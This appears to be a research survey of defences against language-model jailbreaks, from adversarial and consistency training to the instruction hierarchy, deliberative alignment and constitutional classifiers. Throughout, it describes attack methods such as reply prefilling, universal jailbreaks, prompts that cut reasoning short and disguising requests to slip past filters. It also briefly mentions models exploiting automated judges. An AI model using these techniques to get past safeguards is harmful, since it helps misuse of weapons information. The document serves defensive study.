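The last step partly reflects extra attempts. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't show whether circuit breakers make a model harder to break. Schwinn and Geisler caution that the attack assumes access to the model's weights. Chatbot users can only send text, so the result matters mostly for open-weight models. They recommend the attack as a sanity check to catch evaluations that were too easy.

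The caveat doesn't support the original claim that circuit breakers would withstand attacks nobody had anticipated. Schwinn and Geisler reported that other evaluators were already finding handwritten jailbreaks that worked, and the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* later also succeeded 100% of the time. But Schwinn and Geisler didn't repeat the prefilling test, and its drop from 84.9% to 3.3%, without any training on prefilled replies, is still good evidence that the training changed more than the opening words.

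### Attacks inside the network

Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but like embedding training, it trains the model against an attacker. This attacker changes activations in the middle of the network as well as the embeddings at its input. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, chose the middle because a network represents more abstract features there, so a small change might stand in for many differently worded attacks.

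Take a harmful request $x$, with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. Call the part of the network before the altered layer $f_\theta$ and the part after it $g_\theta$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$, within a size limit $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change:

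$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The team altered activations in four layers at once, spaced through the network, each with its own limit. They changed activations only at the prompt's positions, not the reply's, because the attacker and the model had different target replies.

The team compared the original Llama-3-8B with two retrained versions. One had extra refusal training, and the other had refusal training and changes to the embeddings and hidden layers.

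| Attack success on Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, an older text search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Computed suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Long prompts of examples, plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Plain refusal training accounts for much of the improvement, including most of the drop in the success of prefilling attacks. It trained the model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals, which may be why it affected more than the opening words. But it also made PAIR attacks succeed more often, and training against internal attacks brought PAIR's success rate down to 3.3%. The table can't separate the effect of attacking hidden layers from that of attacking embeddings, since the last version did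 both. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The method also takes little compute. On Llama 2, it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model.

The attacks' measured success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the replies their automated judge flagged were false alarms. A more serious limitation is that all six attacks were existing methods, and none was adapted to the new training. When the researchers tried to break the retrained Llama-3 by hand, they found it relatively difficult but did find prompts that worked.

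### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

Many jailbreaks take a request that the model would refuse and add text that makes it comply. If the model already responds properly to the request without that text, its refusal can be used as the training target for the version with it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of training models to behave as though the added text weren't there.

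The output version starts with a plain harmful request that the model refuses. The researchers add a jailbreak to the request and keep the pair of requests if the model then complies. They fine-tune the model to answer the jailbroken request with its original refusal. This took between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The model's newly generated refusals match its current rules and abilities, whereas a stored collection of refusals can teach it outdated rules or the style of a weaker model.

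The activation version trains the model to process the two prompts alike, before it writes anything:

$$\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h^{\text{old}}_{t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the model's activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and "old" marks the model before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. When the researchers tried to match every position, training became unstable.

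On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, output training cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks worked 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training. Activation training did better on harmless requests that look harmful, with the model answering 88.3% of them, compared with 75.5% after output training. But the tests contained only 191 such requests, and the margins of error are wide. Combining the two methods gave nearly the same result as output training alone.

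Training that acts inside the network isn't automatically more effective. Irpan and colleagues expected activation training to be either impractical or much more effective, but it was neither. The two versions also changed the model differently. In a smaller model, output training moved the activations for the two prompts further apart even as the replies became more alike.

The 2.9% comes from a fixed set of prompts, which mixed jailbreaks seen in training with new ones, so it is weak evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. The method also depends on the model already refusing the plain request. If the model answers it, consistency training will teach it to answer the disguised one too, so the team filtered such cases out.

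Output training doesn't obviously help with depth either, because each target reply is a refusal from its first word and gives the model no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already begun. Irpan and colleagues suggest combining it with the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. The model would begin the answer that the jailbreak got from it, then switch at a random point to the reply it gives to the same request without the jailbreak.

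### Prefilling in 2026

Two years after Qi and colleagues published a remedy, prefilling still worked on every open-weight model in the largest test of the attack. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), of the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models from six developers. They used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wrote five variants of each kind of prefill for each request. For comparison, they sent each request the same number of times without a prefill. They counted an answer only if two automated judges both rated it as real help.

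An attacker who could use all the prefills succeeded on nearly every request to most of the leading models. The most resistant model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking, still gave harmful help on 75% of requests. Larger models in a family were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

Recent models showed signs of progress. Across six of them, a generic agreeable opening worked on only 19.6% of requests on average, while the most effective kind of prefill worked on 73.7%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Prefills placed in that thinking worked on only 25% of requests, but the rate rose to at least 99% when Struppek and colleagues adapted the attack to the model's format. They don't establish which of these developers, if any, trained on recovery examples, but the results are what one would expect if training had covered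 the simplest openings and little else.

Several reasoning models did refuse in their final answer, but only after writing detailed harmful content in their visible thinking. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks, which is reasonable because an attacker can read the thinking. The automated judges couldn't check whether the content was correct.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. In tests FAR.AI published on 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, a rate that by itself would have ranked it among the safest models available. When they supplied the opening of the reply, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. They used the same short text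 every time, and it worked in every area they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which makes it a universal jailbreak.

A model may comply with a harmful request without being able to help much. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before release, which should limit what an attacker gains in that area even if the model complies. In other areas, safety depends more on the model refusing. FAR.AI's earlier *Security Stress Test* of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro also found a single fixed text that worked across many requests, and it noted that a developer can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Moonshot could train a later Kimi to recover from a bad opening, but anyone who keeps the November weights can go on using the old model.

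## Does teaching a model to reason about its rules make refusals hold?

The training described so far teaches a model to refuse through examples of hostile prompts and the beginnings of harmful answers. The developer has written rules for which replies are acceptable, but the model isn't shown them and has to infer them from the examples. In 2024 OpenAI began training models on the rules themselves, hoping the models would apply them to requests the training data didn't cover.

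### Whose instructions count

A chatbot's input combines the system prompt, the user's messages, and material that tools bring in, such as web pages. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that prompt injections and many other attacks work because models give all this text the same priority. They compared this to an operating system that lets every program run with full privileges. They proposed ranking the system prompt first, the user's messages second, and anything a tool returns last. OpenAI later added a rank for developers who build apps on its models, between its own system messages and the user.

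Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the rule precisely. Go through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of replies still allowed after the higher-ranked instructions, and $C_i$ the set of replies that satisfy the next instruction down. Then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

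If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a reply in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in Spanish. If the user asks for the PIN, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's.

Wallace and colleagues created training examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. The model learned to reply as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, and to refuse only when it had no other way to proceed. They also trained an attacking model to write injections for web pages. For simplicity, they treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore.

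They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared the result with a version trained without them. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt rose by 63%. They had deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than the browser. Resistance to these attacks rose by up to 34%, and resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%.

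The jailbreak result is odd because a request for dangerous help need not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. The team even put the test jailbreaks in the system prompt, which had the highest rank, so the ranking can't directly explain the gain. Perhaps the training made the model warier of any text meant to change its behaviour. That would also fit the over-refusal results, where the model refused harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks and innocent questions about its system prompt more often than the comparison version did. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work.

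OpenAI later trained its reasoning model o1 to follow the ranking. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 describes a test in which the model plays a maths tutor, with a system prompt that forbids giving away the answer, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time, and o1 withheld it 95% of the time. But o1 did worse than GPT-4o, with 70% against 82%, on a test of protecting a secret phrase from attacks in the developer's message.

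Guo and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026 with reinforcement learning. A model used as a judge can be wrong about subtle conflicts, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so they used simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as never printing a certain password. During training, an attacking model kept revising the lower-ranked message to defeat the current version of the model. They left out jailbreaks because a short program can't determine whether an answer is dangerous. They also included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

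After this training, GPT-5 Mini resisted 88.2% of attacks by human red-teamers, up from 63.8%. When its system prompt included a safety policy, the training reduced its rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. On an outside test of over-refusal, it answered 90% of harmless requests, down from 91%. Its ordinary replies were preferred to o1's 66% of the time, down from 71%. Guo and colleagues call the red-teaming adaptive, but they also describe using a fixed set of attacks collected from people, so it's unclear how far the attackers could adjust to the retrained model.

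Other groups have since built similar training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes running code for each of two text-processing instructions to produce the right and wrong replies.

### Reading the policy before answering

A ranking settles whose instruction wins, but it doesn't tell a model which answers are dangerous. For that the model needs the developer's content policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blamed earlier failures partly on models having to respond instantly, and partly on their having to infer the policy from labelled examples. In OpenAI's account, even Constitutional AI used its written principles only to produce training data. The new method teaches the text of the policy and trains the model to reason about it before each answer:

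1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Collect prompts and sort them by subject, such as violence or extremism. Give the model each prompt together with the policy for its subject, and record its reasoning and its answer.
3. Have a judge model that can read the policy score the results, and keep the good ones.
4. Remove the policy from the prompts, then fine-tune the model on the prompts, the reasoning and the answers. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns to recall the policy for itself.
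5. Use reinforcement learning, with the judge scoring the model's answers to further prompts against the policy.

In the last step the judge sees only the final answer. The reason, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, is that a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to hide them and still act on them.

OpenAI's own example shows how this could help against unfamiliar attacks. A user sends an encoded request for help avoiding the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, recalls the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses. This directly addresses mismatched generalisation, because a model that first translates a strange request into plain language can apply what it learned about plain requests.

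### What counts as over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by writing harmless prompts that a careless model would refuse and counting how many the tested model answers. XSTest, which was written by hand, has 250 of these, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", where the alarming word has an innocent meaning. It also has 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Strong models now answer nearly all its harmless prompts. The much larger OR-Bench, released in 2024, used language models to rewrite harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound suspicious. It also has a subset of about 1,000 that several models tended to refuse, and 600 harmful requests to expose models that answer everything.

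The o1 system card reports both kinds of error:

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's harder refusal test | No unsafe reply | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations with ChatGPT | No unsafe reply | 94.5% | 98% |
| XSTest | Harmless request answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| OpenAI's standard test | Harmless request answered | 91% | 93% |
| Requests with images | No unsafe reply | 99% | 96% |
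| Requests with images | Harmless request answered | 48% | 96% |

OpenAI described o1 as better both at avoiding unsafe replies and at not refusing harmless requests. On XSTest the improvement amounts to four prompts out of 250, which could easily be chance. The text results better support the narrower claim that o1 gave far fewer unsafe replies without refusing more harmless requests. With images, o1 was slightly less safe but stopped refusing about half of the harmless requests.

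OpenAI also tested o1 on jailbreaks from ChatGPT traffic, publicly known jailbreaks, jailbreaks written by red-teamers, and the StrongREJECT collection. For StrongREJECT, it scored each model against only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request. The o1 models did significantly better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT. But these attacks were all static, and the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed them against models without this training. He expected new attacks aimed at o1's reasoning.

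The comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from the policy training, since o1 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried the method on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, training them on reasoning written by other "teacher" models. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. When they sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had received an unsafe reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. The students had learned to reason about safety but applied that reasoning unreliably, so an attacker who repeats a request has a better chance of getting an unsafe reply.

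To find out where the unsafe replies came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its earlier self, using the same divergence that Qi and colleagues had measured token by token. Averaged over the whole text, the divergence was lower for unsafe replies, which means they were closer to what the model would have written before the training. They then had the system pick, from eight replies, the one whose internal activations least resembled the old model's. This cut attack success by between 28% and 35% on three benchmarks, but performance fell by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge. The students were small and learned from another model's reasoning, while OpenAI trains a strong model on its own reasoning, so o1 may have kept less of its old behaviour. Still, the results show that a model can imitate reasoning about a policy without basing its behaviour on that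 policy.

### More time to think

A model that applies its rules by reasoning might apply them better if it reasons for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by varying how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training either model on the attacks.

The first tests used tasks where an attack's success is easy to judge. The model had to solve a sum and ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker might try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the space with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. In others, a language model wrote the attack and revised it up to 25 times. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned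 more. Attacks that hid instructions in web pages followed the same pattern.

Attack success sometimes rose with more reasoning before it fell. With very little reasoning, o1-mini couldn't do the extra multiplication that the attacker wanted, so the attack failed. In 2023, encoded requests had likewise failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it lacked the ability to follow them.

Forty red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They looked for 20 working prompts at each level and then tried them on the other levels.

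| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |

Going from the least reasoning to the most roughly doubled the work needed to find an attack. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences between the middle levels are not meaningful. The extra work helps against casual users, but this protection is much weaker than on the arithmetic tasks, where attack success rates were near zero.

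More reasoning stopped helping in the test closest to real misuse. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking model a list of harmful requests to rephrase freely, and it succeeded within a few attempts however much the target model reasoned. Putting the requests in the past tense and adding many examples of compliance worked up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording. More reasoning didn't clearly help there either.

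Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent from the request, and an informative answer to what remained might break no rule. But the judge compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted the attack as a success. In one case, the model answered a past-tense question about plagiarism with an overview of familiar methods, which posed little danger. The researchers compare the model to a court and the policy to the law. More time to think can improve the court's decisions, but it can't close a loophole in the law.

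This explanation is plausible, and the samples they printed support it. It also means their experiment can't show whether longer reasoning stops an adaptive attacker who wants dangerous information. Longer reasoning did almost always help against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks.

### Attacks on the reasoning

When a model relies on reasoning to refuse, attackers can target that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made models think less, which brought back much of the vulnerability that comes with short reasoning. The prompt worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. Developers can watch for suspiciously short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, except at the lowest reasoning setting. In those long cases, the models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might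 deliberately cause.

A model's reasoning can also reveal harmful information, even if its final answer is a refusal. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning made small open models more robust when attackers couldn't read it, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could. This may be because longer reasoning has more chances to reveal something harmful. If each sentence had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, a hundred sentences would reveal something harmful about 10% of the time and a thousand about 63%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, and Struppek and colleagues found several such models that wrote out harmful detail in their reasoning before refusing.

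In a 2026 test, the effect of reasoning varied widely between models. A researcher tried one universal jailbreak on 23 models, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and ran each model with high reasoning and with as little reasoning as it allowed. High reasoning cut the jailbreak's success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and from 20% to zero on the newer Kimi K3. K3's reasoning explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86% of cases. Reasoning did not protect Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted the jailbreak at once and seemed to use the extra reasoning to plan a more detailed harmful answer. Gemini 3 and 3.1 became more resistant with reasoning but remained far from immune.

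These figures count only replies with the highest score for harmful help, so a zero doesn't rule out partial help. The researcher also used a static jailbreak, without adapting it to any model's reasoning. Even so, the contrast between generations suggests that reasoning protects a model only if it has been trained to use that reasoning to check the request.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments that varied the model's initial robustness. Extra reasoning helped most when models were already robust, and did little for weak ones. The proposed explanation is that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions when the parts of an attack resemble its training data. If that is right, adversarial training makes reasoning more useful, and longer reasoning is unlikely to make up for skipping that training.

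### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches the model to comply or refuse based on what the user seems to want, so rewording a request to hide bad intent can get it answered. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded one in full and flatly refused the blunter one.

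Many questions in biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask them. A yes-or-no rule forces a developer to either turn away the researcher or give the attacker full instructions, even though a general explanation would often be enough for the researcher and of little use to the attacker.

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025 in an attempt to train models to take that middle course. The method keeps the steps of deliberative alignment, but the fine-tuning examples now show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the model considers whether its reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user wants instructions for something harmful.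 The model should still refuse if the user openly states a harmful aim.

The main change is in the reinforcement learning. One score, $s$, measures how well the reply keeps to the policy, and another, $h$, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

If a user asks a dual-use question, detailed instructions that clearly break the policy have $s=0$ and get no reward, however helpful they are. A bare refusal might have $s=1$ and $h=0.1$, for a reward of 0.1, while a sound general explanation with $s=1$ and $h=0.6$ gets 0.6. The model therefore gets the most reward by being as helpful as the policy allows. Because $s$ can also take values between 0 and 1, a mild violation reduces the reward less than a severe one.

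To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this part of the training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged the replies to 2,000 prompts, which ranged from harmless to malicious:

| Human judgment | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
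|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Reply is the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

An automated judge also rated replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. The controlled pair also showed a gain on dual-use prompts, but its two versions were about equally safe on malicious ones. On malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, the safe-completion version did slightly worse. So most of GPT-5's advantage on malicious prompts probably came from something other than safe completions.

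The remaining mistakes were milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A yes-or-no test like XSTest would not measure this difference, and partial answers, which are neither refusals nor full compliance, would be hard to classify. Yuan and colleagues instead measured helpfulness on a four-point scale, counting only safe replies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a different method with the same aim, which keeps the refusal but adjusts the model's activations so that the model explains itself and offers alternatives.

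None of these comparisons involved someone trying to break the model. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, GPT-5's system card showed StrongREJECT results comparable to those of o3 and GPT-4o, and at least three security firms reported jailbreaks within a day of the launch. NeuralTrust got instructions for an incendiary weapon in three messages and Tenable in four, both by approaching the subject gradually. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% with no safety instructions in the system prompt and 57.1% with basic ones. The firms chose their own tests, and information about simple incendiary weapons is easy to find, but neither their reports nor the system card shows a clear improvement against jailbreaks. Safe completions made GPT-5 more useful and its ordinary mistakes less serious, which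 is what the training rewarded.

### Rules with reasons

A model taught a rule but not its purpose may misjudge where the rule applies. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, and said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

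Teaching a model the reasons for its rules could help it handle situations that the rule writers didn't foresee. But an attacker who can't deny that a rule exists can still claim that its purpose doesn't apply to them, and a model trained to weigh purposes has to consider the claim. That may be a good argument for keeping firm rules where a mistake would do the most harm.

The closest experiment so far tested training in good character more than training in explained rules. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare into ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 tests of behaviour, including some in subjects that the trait training hadn't covered, this model did better than one trained with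 the same computing power. Prompts to play a harmful character, such as one who gives misleading health advice, also affected it less, while prompts to be more helpful worked as well as before.

This is encouraging evidence that training on broad traits can make good behaviour harder to dislodge. But the attackers used role-play prompts to make the model behave badly, which is different from an expert spending weeks on a universal jailbreak for weapons information. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the model kept more of its good behaviour than a comparison model when both were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not explain the difference. A direct test of explained principles would train two copies of a model on the same rules, give only one of them the reasons, and let attackers adapt to each. Neither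 Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a test.

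## How much protection comes from training and how much from filters around the model?

The training methods described so far all change the model itself. Since 2025, leading developers have also relied heavily on safeguard classifiers, filters that now provide much of the protection against chatbots helping with weapons and cyberattacks. When an attack on a commercial chatbot fails, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the training works.

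Developers turned to filters because trained defences kept failing while the possible harm from misuse grew. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken circuit breakers within hours of their release. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of a large set of jailbreaks by itself. A filter has an easier job than the model because it only has to recognise harm, while the model also has to be helpful. Its developer can also retrain it without changing the rest of the chatbot.

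### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues built their filters from a constitution, a list in plain language of what to allow and what to block. (Anthropic uses a different constitution to train Claude.) For example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The method works as follows:

1. Write down the harmful and the harmless categories. The harmless ones matter because they teach the filter where to stop.
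2. Have a language model without safety training write questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Have a model write further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. Fine-tune two language models on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text. One becomes the input filter, which reads the user's messages, and the other becomes the output filter, which reads the chatbot's reply.

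The output filter has to work while the user is already reading the reply, so at every token it estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful. If $z_t$ is its raw score at token $t$, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability, the estimate during training is

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, only the highest probability so far counts, as when the filter is in use. If the limit is 0.6 and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the filter stops the reply at the second token, and the low third value doesn't restart it.

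Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype filter. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but it relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged a reply. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so the result is weak evidence about a filter that a company could actually use.

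A second version was usable. On synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by filters of this kind. The blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. A real attacker would have no grader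 and might have to start again after an update.

### Cheaper filters that see more

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two further weaknesses in the first design. An attacker could get a harmful request past the input filter by scattering it through harmless-looking material. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which the output filter would not recognise because it checked answers without the questions. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. But the gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

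Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, so the team put a lighter filter in front of it and passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced those activations.

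Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A conversation that ends badly may begin innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling the beginning harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the loss at each position by how harmful it looked:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

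If there were only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the first would get about 0.2% of the weight and the second would get the rest. The probe can therefore label the innocent beginning of a harmful conversation harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag can end a reply.

Probes also help because they make different mistakes from separate filters. On a fixed set of past jailbreaks, a probe combined with a small filter did better than two separate filters combined, even though the two filters used more compute. After a jailbreak suppresses a refusal, the model's activations often still carry a signal of harm, which a probe can use.

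| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight.

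The last system clearly uses much less compute than the first, but it is less certain that it is more robust. If the two were equally easy to break, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in the last system about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through. The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but a newer build of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the probe therefore can't account for most of that drop.

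According to a footnote, outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute presented an automated method that also defeated leading classifiers.

### Repairing a filter after an attack

If attackers can eventually break any filter, it matters how fast the developer can repair it. Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole family after seeing a few examples, an approach they called rapid response. They tested it on six kinds of attack:

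1. Spot a successful jailbreak in use.
2. Ask a language model to summarise its strategy and write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The team generated about 1,000 per strategy.
3. Fine-tune the input filter on these variants and on harmless requests.
4. Reset the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

With a single example of each strategy, the defense cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of held-back variants, such as attacks using a different encoding, more than 15-fold. Generating more variants helped a great deal. Having a model write text-matching rules instead of retraining the filter took fewer resources and worked well on attacks of the same kind, but much less well on new variants.

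The researchers chose the new variants in advance, so the 15-fold figure doesn't show how the repaired filter would fare against someone probing it for gaps. The method also lets the first attacks through. That may be acceptable when an attacker needs weeks of help with a complicated project, but much less so when one answer is enough. Somebody also has to notice the jailbreak, which is hard if the attacker uses it rarely and keeps it private.

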